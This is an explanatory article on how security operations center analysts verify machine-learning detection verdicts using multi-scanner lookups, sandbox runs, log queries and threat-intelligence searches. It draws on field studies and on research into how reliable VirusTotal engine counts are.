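# How security analysts re-check machine-learning verdicts with their familiar tools

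## What happens between a machine-learning verdict and an analyst's decision?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and handles alerts from its detection software. Some of that software uses a machine-learning model trained on large collections of harmless and harmful examples. The model labels a new file, connection or login as malicious or benign, or gives it a score, and this output is its verdict. An analyst then has to decide what to do, and often checks the flagged item with other tools first. The analyst may look a file up in a service that pools results from many antivirus products, run it on an isolated machine, search the organisation's own logs, or read what other defenders have reported about it. Checking an item this way before acting on the verdict is called re-verification.

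A verdict has an effect only if a person acts on it or has allowed the software to act alone, which many SOCs are reluctant to do. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study based on interviews with 21 SOC practitioners, opens with the case of the American retailer Target. In 2013 attackers planted malware on Target's network to steal customers' card details. A detection product that Target had installed months before, for $1.6 million, flagged the malware. The company's SOC in Bangalore saw the alarm and passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The product could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues do not consider the setting unusual, because SOCs that have seen many false alarms do not want software to interrupt the business because of another one.

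### From sensor to queue

A typical SOC team has two to ten people, including analysts who handle the alerts and engineers who keep the tools running, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). Written procedures, called playbooks, describe how to handle each kind of alert and whom to call. An organisation may staff its own SOC or hire a provider that monitors many customers at once.

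The data comes from sensors. A firewall blocks unwanted connections, a network intrusion detection system compares traffic with known attack patterns, and an agent on each computer watches files and programs. Bridges, Rice and colleagues (2023) describe this equipment in *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* and visited one SOC that took in up to 100 gigabytes of such data a day. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects the records, converts them to a common format, links those that seem to belong together and ranks the results. Some practitioners call the output of a single tool an "alert" and what the SIEM generates from several tools an "alarm", but many authors use the two words interchangeably.

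A new detection then enters a queue. Microsoft says that in the SOC that protects its own organisation, the case-management system automatically opens an incident once a tool detects a likely attack, and the team's response time is measured from that moment. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), describes three tiers of analysts. A Tier 1 analyst triages the incident, deciding whether to close it, investigate it or pass it on. Tier 2 investigates what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for attackers that no tool has flagged.

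The most junior analysts therefore decide which alerts everyone else sees. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues observed Tier 1 analysts at a commercial SOC. These analysts were interns from master's programmes in cybersecurity, with two weeks of training and about three months on the job. If such an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert, the response to a real attack may start much later.

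Analysts also have many alerts to dismiss. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted 115.6 million network alerts raised at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois from April 2018 to July 2022. The center's nine-person SOC faced between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Since 2020, an automatic system has handled some of these alerts, for instance by blocking the addresses involved.

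### A rule and a score

A detection rule states a condition that somebody wrote and that anyone with access can read. In YARA, which the scanning service VirusTotal likens to a programming language for recognising malware, an analyst can write a rule that flags, for example, any file under one megabyte that contains two particular strings of text. When the rule fires, the analyst can open the flagged file, find the strings and judge whether they mean what the rule's writer thought they meant.

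A machine-learning detector has no condition that an analyst can look up to explain a verdict. It measures many features of a file, such as its size, the system functions it calls and how random its bytes look, and combines them into a score using weights set in training. The verdict depends on whether the score passes a threshold, so a file that scores 0.93 counts as malicious if the threshold is 0.90 but not if it is 0.95. Unless the vendor has calibrated the scores against real outcomes, a score of 0.93 does not mean that 93 in 100 such files are malicious. Explanation tools partly make up for the lack of a condition to look up by showing which features drove a verdict.

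In practice, the contrast between rules and models is less sharp. An incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that commercial products often come with a one-sentence description of each detection, without revealing the logic, so a closed rule may look much like a model to an analyst. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* and heard that even open rules are hard to read when somebody else wrote them. One participant dealt with this by asking the rule's author, which isn't possible with a model's learned weights.

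The practitioners in that study relied on rules for most behaviour they had seen before and on models for the smaller remainder they had not. If that division is typical, machine-learning verdicts tend to concern the behaviour that analysts have the least experience with.

The rarity of attacks adds to the difficulty, because even a very accurate detector then raises mostly false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues point to this base-rate problem, which Stefan Axelsson formalised for intrusion detection. Suppose that 100,000 files pass through a detector in a week and ten of them are malicious. The detector catches all ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. The analysts then face about 1,010 flagged files, of which roughly 1,000, or 99%, are harmless.

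### The four familiar checks

In a multi-scanner lookup, the analyst submits the item to a service such as VirusTotal, which combines more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists and shows each engine's label, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. For a file, the analyst can also send just the hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, to find out whether the service has already scanned it, as Wazuh's *What is VirusTotal* explains.

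Sandbox detonation means running the file on an isolated machine and recording which files it writes, which programs it starts, and which addresses it contacts. This shows the analyst how the file behaved, but only in that one run.

A log query searches the SIEM for traces of the file, or of an address connected with it, on the organisation's machines. It can show who downloaded the file, whether anyone opened it and what the computer did next, if the sensors recorded those events.

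A threat-intelligence search compares the hash, address or domain with shared information on known attackers and their methods. A match can link the file to a particular campaign, which helps the analyst decide what to look for next.

### One flagged file

The invented case below largely follows the order of work in Bridges and colleagues' test procedures. They built a simulated network to test products that automate SOC routines, and wrote the procedures after talking to many SOC operators. In the malware procedure, an endpoint agent quarantines a file, then the analyst gets a VirusTotal score and marks the file benign, suspicious or malicious. Suspicious files go to a sandbox. In the network procedure, the analyst searches the SIEM for affected machines.

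An accounts clerk downloads a free PDF converter. The security agent on the clerk's computer quarantines the installer and raises an alert because its model scored the file at 0.93. The Tier 1 analyst copies the file's hash into a multi-scanner service, such as VirusTotal, to check whether other detectors flag it. Six of 70 engines do, most with generic labels. Under the procedure of Bridges and colleagues, a middling result like this makes the file "suspicious", and the analyst opens a ticket. If the service had no record of the hash, the analyst would have to decide whether to upload the file itself, and VirusTotal may share uploaded files with its paying customers.

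The analyst next runs the program in a sandbox to see what it does. It installs a working PDF converter, but it also sets itself to start at every login and contacts an unfamiliar domain every ten minutes. This behavior gives the analyst a reason for concern that does not depend on anyone's label.

The log query shows what happened in this organisation. The clerk's copy never ran, because the agent quarantined it on arrival. But when the analyst searches for the domain from the sandbox run, the results show that a second computer, an old laptop without an agent, has been contacting it since the morning. Finding the laptop's owner may take several more lookups. At the university SOC where Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) did the fieldwork for *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the SIEM returns only an internal network address. The analyst looks up that address in a second system to identify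 the device and in a third to identify the person.

Finally, the analyst searches threat intelligence to find out who is behind the domain. A security company has linked it to a group that steals passwords saved in web browsers. This adds little to the evidence that the file is malicious, but it suggests that the laptop's owner should change some passwords today.

The analyst can now close the alert, isolate a machine or escalate. The clerk's computer needs nothing more. The laptop should come off the network, and the case should go to Tier 2, because an attacker may already have the passwords. If the sandbox run had shown only a PDF converter, and the logs no odd connections, the analyst could have released the file and closed the alert as a mistake. What an analyst may do also depends on the employer. Yang and colleagues report that when an attacker got into a misconfigured database server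 at the Illinois center in November 2021 and used it to scan other machines, the SOC's own analysts cut off access to and from the server. A lead analyst at an outsourced SOC told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team had no authority to shut down communications and could only notify the customer.

Few real cases follow all four steps in this order. Some analysts at the university SOC looked up every outside address before checking the internal logs. Others identified the machine first and skipped the outside lookups once they found an innocent explanation for the traffic, such as a routine software update.

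### Three purposes of a check

Two analysts can run the same lookup on the same file for different reasons. One may want to know whether the model was right ("Is this alert real?"), and the other what the attacker is doing. Interviews by Mink and colleagues distinguish these two questions. A check tests the model only if some possible result would lead the analyst to overrule it. The sandbox run on the PDF converter meets that standard. The threat-intelligence search hardly does, because the analyst had already made up their mind about the file.

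Analysts also re-check a verdict to find out whether the event matters in their organisation. For alerts from one of its products, Microsoft advises analysts to ask how common the alert is in their own environment and whether the same kinds of computers or users set it off. Outside services cannot supply that information. Banstola and colleagues describe a series of alerts at a university about a tunnelling service, which gives outsiders a route to a machine inside the network. Each alert looked odd by itself, but the analysts knew that students run their own devices and set up such tunnels all the time. In a study by Alahmadi and colleagues, a participant investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company.

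Analysts may also run a check to put evidence in the case file that other people will accept. Analysts at the university SOC told Banstola and colleagues that they always attach screenshots from VirusTotal, the SIEM and their other sources to the closing report, where reviewers expect to find them. Moosmann and colleagues note that SOC staff may also have to justify themselves to customers, especially after a wrong decision. An analyst who has already decided may therefore still run the lookup to get a screenshot for the report. This complicates measuring re-verification from tool records, because a logged VirusTotal query shows that the analyst looked but not whether the result could have changed the decision.

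### False positives and benign triggers

Even if the analyst concludes that nothing bad happened, the detector may have been right about what it detected. Yang and colleagues define a false positive as harmless activity that a tool wrongly identifies as an attack, and a benign trigger as a correctly matched event with a legitimate business explanation. Their example of a benign trigger is an alert about an outdated version of Java. The version is vulnerable, but the organisation needs it for an old system and has accepted the risk. A vulnerability scan that the security team scheduled is another example.

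The distinction affects how to interpret complaints about false alarms. The title of the study by Alahmadi and colleagues comes from a lead analyst who put false positives at 99% of all alarms. The researchers conclude that most of these are benign triggers, but they counted no alarms, and their clearest support comes from an incident responder at a different SOC. Yang and colleagues did count alerts at the Illinois center, and classed 49% as benign triggers and at least 27% as failed attack attempts. They could link only 0.01% to successful attacks. Those are network alerts, mostly from written rules, on an unusually open research network, so the shares may be quite different for a model that judges files.

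Vendors have built the distinction into the labels analysts use to close a case. Microsoft's SIEM requires a closing reason and lists "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected" separately from "False Positive, incorrect alert logic". Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* give a penetration test, in which hired testers attack the organisation with its permission, as an example of the benign kind. The label affects what happens afterwards. *Reduce time to response with classification* (Saban, 2022) explains that customers generally do not want to see a false positive again, but should expect further alerts about tolerated activity because a real attacker could one day trigger the same alert. Other SOCs record less. The one that Kersten and colleagues studied sorted alerts only into successful attacks and everything else, so its count of dismissed alerts could not be used to work out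 how often the detectors had been wrong.

People who accept the distinction can still disagree about a case. One SOC in Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews had a customer that sold furniture called a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The rule's condition matched perfectly, which suggests a benign trigger. Expel, a company that runs SOCs for other firms, would probably call it a false positive, because its closing guide uses that label when a detection's logic does not align with its intent.

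When two sides disagree about an alert, they can at least read a rule's condition and argue about it, but with a model they have to ask what it was supposed to detect. For example, a model might flag a remote-control program that the IT department uses to repair staff computers and that intruders also use. If the vendor trained the model to flag tools of that kind, the verdict is correct and the alert is a benign trigger, but if the vendor trained it to flag malware, the verdict is an error. A multi-scanner lookup may not help the analyst decide which it is, since other engines may flag the program for the same reason. A call to the IT department would at least establish whether the program belongs on that computer.

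## Do analysts re-check machine-learning verdicts before they act?

In interviews and surveys, practitioners usually say that someone investigates an alert before anyone acts on it, whatever kind of detector raised it. Researchers have seldom watched analysts do this with a machine-learning tool, though. When one group logged what a team did with a classifier's alerts, the analysts rarely opened the explanation of why the classifier had labelled a file as it did. The interviews and the logs mostly concern different checks, since analysts investigate the event that the model flagged but few also investigate the model itself.

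### What practitioners say they do

Mink and colleagues recruited their 18 practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022 and interviewed each for about an hour. Only two had the title of analyst. Seven were managers, and the others were engineers, developers, researchers and one penetration tester. Twelve of the 18 said they build security tools, and most of those twelve also use them. The interviews therefore record what people in and around SOCs believe about checking, which may differ from what analysts do in practice.

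One manager with 20 years' experience put it most strongly: "I don't know anyone who doesn't investigate before reacting." The remark was about security tools in general, not machine learning. Mink and colleagues cite it to support their claim that analysts do not generally act without some manual verification. When the interviewers asked another manager whether a confidence figure would help, the manager imagined a policy of investigating by hand anything below 70% certainty. Verdicts above that threshold would presumably go through unchecked.

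According to the interview guide, Mink and colleagues asked participants to imagine that their usual tool unexpectedly reports something as malicious, and then to say what they would do. An analyst who did not expect a verdict already has a reason to doubt it, so the answers may not hold for verdicts that look routine. The interviewers also asked whether participants would act differently if the tool were a machine-learning model. That is close to this section's question, but the published counts do not cover the replies.

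The counts do cover how participants verify a tool's output, and a participant could mention several methods:

| Way of verifying a tool's output | Participants who mentioned it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Manual analysis, not further specified | 10 |
| Comparing the results of several tools | 7 |
| Running the tool on other data with known or expected results | 7 |
| Network evidence, such as addresses and traffic patterns | 7 |
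| Evidence from the affected computer, such as logs or memory | 5 |
| Threat-intelligence feeds | 5 |
| Examining the rule that matched | 3 |
| Trust in the tool's developer | 2 |
| Analysing or running the suspicious file | 1 |
| The tool's own confidence figure | 1 |

The most common answer is the vaguest. The categories also do not match the four familiar checks exactly, since a VirusTotal lookup could count as a comparison of tools or as threat intelligence. Only one participant mentioned analysing or running a file, but this is weak evidence that analysts seldom use sandboxes, because the questions were open and the other 17 may not have thought to mention it.

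Alahmadi and colleagues asked more directly how SOC staff decide whether an alarm is real. They surveyed 20 practitioners online, then conducted 21 interviews at seven SOCs, and published both sets of results in 2022. Fifteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that they often have to decide whether an automated alert is accurate, and nobody disagreed. Eighteen agreed that automated systems cannot carry out detection and preliminary analysis alone.

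Analysts can also judge an alert without a second tool, however. Eleven respondents agreed that they sometimes rely on experience and intuition to detect attacks rather than on system alerts. One senior analyst told the interviewers about reading up on customers' working hours, because a network that went quiet on Fridays had once caught the team off guard. An analyst who remembers that customer can dismiss the next such alarm from memory, which may well be the right decision but doesn't count as re-verification.

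Other interviewees described checking further evidence. A lead analyst wanted to see the network data that a signature had matched, plus a few bytes after it, and said that without this nobody could confirm something bad had happened. Another lead analyst did not find any single source useful on its own and had more confidence in an alert once the SIEM had linked it with others. Analysts asked themselves questions such as whether the activity was still going on and which programs had been running on the server. They tended to look for answers first in the tools they trusted.

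Analysts sometimes report alarms to customers before anyone has determined whether they are real. An engineer at an outsourced SOC said that most analysts are afraid of not reporting an alarm, so they report many to be safe. Reporting an alarm is also a way of acting on it, and any further checking is then up to the customer.

The main weakness of this evidence about machine learning is that only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools. Alahmadi and colleagues noticed the low uptake and concentrated their interviews on intrusion detection systems and SIEMs. Their findings describe how SOC staff treat alarms in general, most of which come from written rules.

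### What researchers saw

People may leave out shortcuts when they describe their own work, so observation is more useful here, even with very small samples. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six analysts from US Navy SOCs use two such tools. They worked on the National Cyber Range in Orlando, an isolated test network that the researchers set up with about 1,000 addresses and simulated users. A team attacked the network, starting as if a user had opened a malicious email attachment, then spreading to other machines and copying data out. Each analyst used each tool for 75 minutes and thought aloud while a researcher took notes.

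One of the tools was a commercial product that extracts files from network traffic and scores them from 1 (benign) to 10 (malicious). It displayed a confidence level next to the score, which was always 100%. One analyst found this suspicious and asked, "Why trust this score?" The suspicion was reasonable, because analysts cannot use a figure that never changes to decide which verdicts need a second look. Under the 70% policy that the manager in the earlier interviews imagined, analysts using this product would never have investigated anything by hand.

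The other tool, Situ, gives network traffic a higher score the more unusual it is. Unusual traffic is often harmless, so the analysts had to work out for themselves what a score meant, and they did so in different ways. One looked only at scores above a certain value and then discounted events that transferred few bytes. Another looked at which part of the tool had contributed most to a score, but mainly followed the connections between addresses. Only one of the six claimed to understand how Situ calculated its scores, although the researchers had explained it beforehand.

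These analysts did more than accept a number, but it is unclear whether they would have re-checked it elsewhere. In their jobs they used tools such as SIEMs and packet analysers, but the exercise had them work in each tested tool's own interface, and the researchers did not measure any re-checking outside it. Despite their doubts, the analysts were overwhelmingly positive when the researchers asked whether they would use the tested tools at work.

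The best record of analysts handling a classifier's verdicts in live work comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues followed a team of eleven analysts who took turns handling incidents (*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, 2022). A classifier labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain, and the label appeared on the analysts' main dashboard.

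The researchers added a tool that explained labels with a bar chart of the ten features that had influenced the label most. To see the chart, an analyst had to leave the dashboard, open the program that scans files and expand a menu. The researchers gave a day of training and programmed the software to record whether anyone looked at the chart. They collected logs for 36 days before introducing the tool, when an older form of explanation was available, and for 43 days afterwards.

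The logs cover 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" for deeper investigation. They opened the old explanation in two of the nine events before the change and the new one in two of the eight events after it. Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that the analysts based their decisions on other sources, mainly the incident-tracking system. The researchers had expected that understanding how the model reached its verdicts would help with triage, but they now call that a false premise.

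Practical problems may explain part of the neglect. Some analysts said they did not use the tool because they had missed the training, and the chart was in an awkward place. The researchers also analysed only the 17 promoted events, so their results do not show whether anybody opened an explanation before dismissing one of the other 2,817 alerts. A questionnaire on trust was little help because only one of the eleven analysts filled it in.

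The Sandia analysts usually agreed with the classifier, but they do not seem to have simply obeyed it. The classifier gave a definite label in 16 of the 17 events, and the analysts agreed with it in 15. But in 11 of the 17, that label was "benign", which would have given analysts who simply obeyed the classifier little reason to promote the files. Nyre-Yu and colleagues do not explain why files labelled benign were among the classifier's alerts. They do mention that the organisation's detectors overlap and that the files which reach analysts have often received contradictory predictions. Probably something else had raised a doubt about these files, and the analysts looked into it and then agreed with the classifier.

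The tracking system also recorded between 10 and 85 views per event, with a median of 26. The most-viewed event was the only one in which an analyst disagreed with the classifier, and it was still under investigation when the study ended. Two events labeled "malicious" closed in less than a minute, perhaps because the analysts had checked the files before promoting them or because they needed very little checking. The analysts kept going back to the event records but hardly ever to the account of the model's reasoning.

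### The event and the model

Nyre-Yu and colleagues write in their discussion that the analysts' workflow did not include validating the output of detectors, and in their conclusion that existing tools serve to validate the output of AI models. These descriptions of their result sound incompatible, but they can both be right because "validate" covers two different jobs.

To check the event, an analyst finds out what a particular file or login did and whether it was harmful. The evidence comes from outside the model, in the file itself, the logs or another organisation's reports, and the analyst uses it to decide one case. Checking the model means finding out whether its verdicts should be trusted, which requires knowing which features it relied on or how often it has been right about similar items.

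In the invented case of the PDF converter, the analyst investigated only the event and reached a sound decision without knowing why the model had scored the file so high. But suppose the model gives high scores to every installer compressed with a certain program. One analyst will investigate a harmless installer and clear it, and a colleague will clear another the next week. Each will have caught an error without learning that the errors have a common cause. To discover that, somebody would have to collect the past alerts on such installers and count how many were harmless.

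An analyst with a queue of alerts has little reason to work out how a classifier arrived at its verdict. Nyre-Yu and colleagues point out that a classifier is only one of many detectors, which often contradict each other, and that finding out why one of them raised an alert may not be the quickest way to a decision. The analyst can look at the suspicious file instead. The researchers add that taking the same manual steps whatever the source of the alert may make analysts more consistent and less prone to bias.

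Mink and colleagues counted methods for checking the event and methods for testing the tool. Participants can check the event against network evidence, evidence from the affected computer and threat intelligence. They can test the tool by running it on data with known results, which seven of 18 participants mentioned. That is surprisingly many compared with the Sandia logs, and the reason may be that two-thirds of the interviewees build tools. The participant who described the practice in most detail was a researcher who tests rules and models on historical data to see whether they produce false positives. The published counts do not separate analysts from developers, so this explanation remains a guess.

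At Sandia, too, the people who check the model are a different group from the analysts. After the explanation tool had failed with the analysts, Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three people who maintain the classifier or support that work. Maintainers look for wrong predictions and decide whether each sample is really malicious, sometimes by redoing the investigation. They then consider adding the sample to the training data. They were more interested in explanations than the analysts were. They also wanted a figure for how certain the model was of each prediction, which the tool didn't provide.

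In this division of labour, the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model, which Nyre-Yu and colleagues call a "strange paradox of trust". If an analyst relies on the model's label when closing a case, and a maintainer then treats the closed case as correct, the model's mistake can return to it as training data. The researchers did not find an instance of this, and a maintainer who redoes the investigation would prevent it. But the arrangement works only if analysts check events largely independently of the model's verdict.

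### Rules get checked too

Very little of this behaviour seems to be a reaction to machine learning. Kersten and colleagues (2025) observed five junior analysts handling alerts from written rules for network traffic and system logs. The researchers took 178 alerts from the SOC's real work and produced another 22 by replaying ten attacks into its sensors. Each alert went to two analysts, who thought aloud as they worked, for a total of 400 investigations.

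The analysts had to classify every alert, as they do in their normal job, so the experiment could not have found that they skip investigations altogether. They often relied on assumptions or on what they already knew without considering all the relevant evidence, and they jumped back and forth between different parts of the SIEM. Their approach depended on the analyst and the kind of alert. The thoroughness of an investigation can therefore vary widely, even when there is no model to trust or distrust.

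Banstola and colleagues, who spent about fourteen months in a university SOC developing an AI assistant, also report that triage ordinarily consists of gathering evidence from tools and logs. Of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed, 15 discussed ways to verify a machine-learning tool and 11 discussed ways to verify rules. The gap is small and the interviews were mainly about machine learning, so these counts don't establish that people verify models more often. The researcher who tests tools on historical data said the process was basically the same for both.

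Machine learning takes away one quick check. Three participants in the same study said they verify an alert by examining the matched rule, and a model has no such rule. A manager compared machine learning to a car's "check engine light", which signals a problem but leaves the driver to spend time finding out what it is. This suggests that analysts will turn to outside evidence more often for a model's verdict than for a readable rule, because they have less to go on at the start.

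That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. To test it, researchers would give the same analysts comparable alerts, some from a rule and some from a model, and record which tools they opened. They would also have to account for the kind of case, because if SOCs use models mainly for behaviour that their rules do not cover, analysts may check those alerts more carefully because the behaviour is unfamiliar rather than because a model flagged it.

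### What the newer surveys count

All the evidence on machine-learning tools so far dates from 2022 or earlier, and such tools have spread since. According to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), based on 444 responses and published by the SANS Institute, a training organisation for security staff, 79% of SOCs now use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. Help Net Security's *The SOC’s visibility gap comes down to staffing* adds that the teams with a defined workflow have consistent validation, while the others have no shared playbook for checking what the tools produce. Analysts on those other teams may still check every verdict, but without a common procedure, a manager would find it hard to know whether they do.

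*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (Boughton and Reid, 2025) reports a survey of 58 cybersecurity professionals, recruited largely through LinkedIn. Only 19% reported high trust in AI recommendations, and another 34% reported partial trust. One respondent wrote that the team uses AI to flag issues but that "a human still needs to verify". About 29% said their organisation lets AI act alone only where the impact is low. Boughton and Reid were interested in machine learning, not chatbots, but they did not define AI for their respondents, some of whom may have understood it more broadly.

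Analysts who distrust a verdict do not necessarily check it. Another respondent wrote, "If I can't see why it flagged something, I don't act on it." Taken literally, this means the analyst does nothing about an unexplained alert. The alarm at Target also led to no action.

Some verdicts may also never reach an analyst. In the survey, 84 percent of respondents said that AI had successfully filtered out or reduced irrelevant alerts, and one reported a drop from 500 alerts a day to 50. Analysts can re-check the remaining 50, but the other 450 have in effect been judged benign, and no one will find out how many of those verdicts were correct unless somebody samples them. Practitioners who say that they always investigate before reacting are therefore describing only the alerts they see.

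A separate SANS survey covered AI in security more generally. It sampled 536 IT and security professionals, and 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, according to OODA Loop's *The best defense against AI attacks*. Common complaints included false positives and confident but wrong output. One respondent described treating AI like a digital intern and checking its work, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026). A security instructor quoted in the same article agreed, but thought that most teams lack the measurements to learn where their tools go wrong. Much of this concerns generative AI that sorts logs or writes up incidents, so the figures are weak evidence about classifiers that label files.

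None of these percentages counts checks. Nobody seems to have published how often analysts follow a machine-learning verdict with a multi-scanner lookup, a sandbox run, a log query or a threat-intelligence search, or how often they do none of these. The closest data is still the table of methods that 18 people happened to mention in 2021 and 2022. Researchers should be able to get better numbers from audit records. Nyre-Yu and colleagues drew part of their data from records that the team's software already kept, and they expect most commercial products to keep similar ones.

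## What does another party's verdict add to the model's?

Even if analysts looked up every file a model flagged, they would not always learn something new. Ullrich (2014), in *The Power of Virustotal to Turn Harmless Binaries Malicious*, describes an incident responder who scanned a copy of a hard drive with ClamAV, a free antivirus program, which flagged a harmless file. The responder did not trust ClamAV and submitted the file to VirusTotal, where 14 of about 50 other engines also flagged it.

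Multi-scanner lookups and threat-intelligence searches collect other parties' opinions of an item. Such an opinion can correct the model if it rests on evidence the model lacked, for instance because a researcher has already analyzed the same file. It adds much less if the other parties used the same engine as the first detector, copied one another or supplied the labels the model learned from. If nobody has an opinion, the analyst learns very little, because new malware and a company's own harmless software both tend to be unknown.

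### From a hash to a report

In a hash lookup, the analyst's computer calculates the file's hash, and the multi-scanner service searches its stored reports for it. If somebody has submitted the same file before, the analyst gets a report with each engine's label and the dates of the first submission and the latest scan. If nobody has, the service has no record. The lookup doesn't trigger a new scan, so the labels may be a few minutes or several years old.

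According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), even when an analyst uploads the file itself, VirusTotal searches for the hash first and forwards the file to antivirus vendors (71 in that study) only if it has no record. To get fresh labels for a known file, the analyst has to request a new analysis. VirusTotal's *I am experiencing a false positive* advises developers to do this before they report a false positive to a vendor, because the vendor may have already fixed the mistake.

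A hash matches only exact copies, so an attacker can change a single byte to produce a file that the service has never seen. SearchSecurity reported that detection rates for Triton, malware that attacks industrial safety systems, fell after the file's hash changed. Brandon Levene of Chronicle, which then ran VirusTotal, suggested that some engines eventually start recognising malware by its hash to keep scanning fast. He thought most engines would catch the altered file if it ran on a real machine.

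### What five of 70 means

A count of 5/70 means that five engines labelled the file malicious in the latest scan. The other 65 did not necessarily judge it harmless, because an engine can return "undetected", "timeout" or "type-unsupported" instead of "harmless" (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*). The count also does not mean that the file has a 7% chance of being malicious, since the engines differ in quality and many are related.

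Google, which owns VirusTotal, does not present the count as a verdict either. Google Threat Intelligence's *False Positive Contacts* says that the service only collects vendors' results and cannot change them. It also says that even 5/60 "doesn't automatically mean 'Bad'" and that 0/60 does not always mean good, and it leaves the decision to the user.

VirusTotal users have not agreed on how many engines must flag a file before it counts as malicious. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 research papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method, 82 set a threshold, and 50 of those counted a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, treats one or two detections as a possible false positive and eight or more as much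 stronger evidence. But a higher threshold also misses more malware.

Zhu and colleagues then tested thresholds on files they knew to be malicious or harmless. They made 120 new malicious files by obfuscating four known ransomware programs, which means scrambling the code so that it still works but is hard to read. They also built 156 ordinary harmless programs from public source code. Any threshold from two to 15 engines separated the two groups well.

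The results were much worse when the harmless files were obfuscated too, which legitimate companies often do to protect their software from copying. The researchers made 80 such files from a text editor and a small sorting program. About three-quarters of the 65 engines flagged at least some of them. About a quarter of the engines, or 16, flagged more than 70%, so the average harmless file must have collected at least 11 detections. Zhu and colleagues had to require between 45 and 55 detections for 95% of the flagged files to be malicious, and then they missed about half the malware. The well-known engines from Microsoft, McAfee, Sophos and Symantec were among those that flagged most of the obfuscated files, whether or not they were malicious.

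The test was small and used only two obfuscation tools, but it is directly relevant to model errors. Suppose again that a model gives high scores to every installer compressed with a certain program. An analyst who looks up one of these installers may find that ten engines also flag it because of the same compression, which would make the model's mistake look like a correct verdict.

### Labels that change

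The count also depends on the day. Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted to VirusTotal on August 31, 2018, and had each one rescanned daily for over a year. The engines changed their labels 2.6 million times. Of these changes, 68% were part of brief glitches in which an engine switched its label and soon switched back, usually the next day. Most changes followed an engine update, but 15% came from engines that gave different labels on consecutive scans with the same version and update date, which the researchers could not explain.

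These glitches matter most when the count is very low. With a threshold of one detection, 42% of the files would have counted as malicious on some days and harmless on others, compared with 3% with a threshold of two. An analyst should therefore give little weight to a change from zero to one. A count that stays above the threshold all year is stable, but it can still be wrong.

Slower changes are more informative. Haq and colleagues followed 1,500 recently shared malware samples for 90 days. On average, 64% of engines detected a sample on the first day and almost 69% after a month, with little improvement after that. In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022), van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues examined reports on 235 million files submitted over a year. They found about 600,000 that no engine detected at first but at least four flagged later. These were only 0.3% of the new files, but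 they consider the estimate conservative because they had just one report for most files. The median delay was seven days, by which time an analyst would normally have closed the alert.

A low count therefore means different things for a file that first appeared an hour ago and for one that has circulated for a year. Haq and colleagues also studied 635,000 known malware samples and found that two-thirds were each detected by at least 60% of engines. An old file with five detections out of 70 doesn't look like typical known malware, but it could still belong to a family that many engines miss, such as Sload, whose samples were detected by only 39% of engines on average. The samples came from a site where people share files they already believe to be malware, so these figures exclude malware that nobody has recognised.

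### When the second opinion repeats the first

The vendor whose product raised the alert may also have an engine on VirusTotal, so one of the five detections may just repeat the original verdict. But the two versions can also disagree. VirusTotal says that vendors very often configure their engines specially for the service, for example with more aggressive detection or unreleased signatures. When Zhu and colleagues compared the VirusTotal and desktop versions of 36 products, the two gave different results for 25% of one set of malicious files and 29% of another. Of these products, 25 caught more malware on VirusTotal, while 26 were more precise on the desktop, meaning that a larger share of the files they flagged was malicious. A disagreement between a product and its own engine on VirusTotal may therefore reflect only a difference in settings.

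Engines with different names can be related too. According to *ClarAVy* (2025), which presents a tool for sorting malware into families, this is mainly because companies license their engines to others, own several products or copy other products' detections. Zhu and colleagues found 16 engines that formed five tight groups. The largest contained BitDefender, GData, ESET-NOD32, Emsisoft, Ad-Aware and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, two engines in this group had nearly identical label histories for 98% of the files. Good engines should agree on easy files, so agreement alone is weak evidence that they are related. But for one file shown in detail, five of the six also changed their labels on the same days.

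In the invented case of the PDF converter, six of 70 engines flagged the installer. If they were these six related engines, the analyst would have gained about one extra opinion. *ClarAVy* counts related engines as a single vote when they give the same label, whereas VirusTotal counts each one separately.

Unrelated vendors can also follow one another's verdicts. VirusTotal shares scan results among participating vendors, which use them to improve their own systems. This can spread mistakes, and VirusTotal (2015) acknowledged the risk of a "snowball effect with detection ratios". To prevent it, the company asked large software developers for information about their files. It marked these files in its reports, told vendors about mistaken detections and tagged the files it distributed so that vendors could ignore the errors. In the first week, with Microsoft as the only participant, vendors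 corrected more than 6,000 false positives. An analyst who looks up a marked file can discover a model's error, because the report shows that a known developer made the file.

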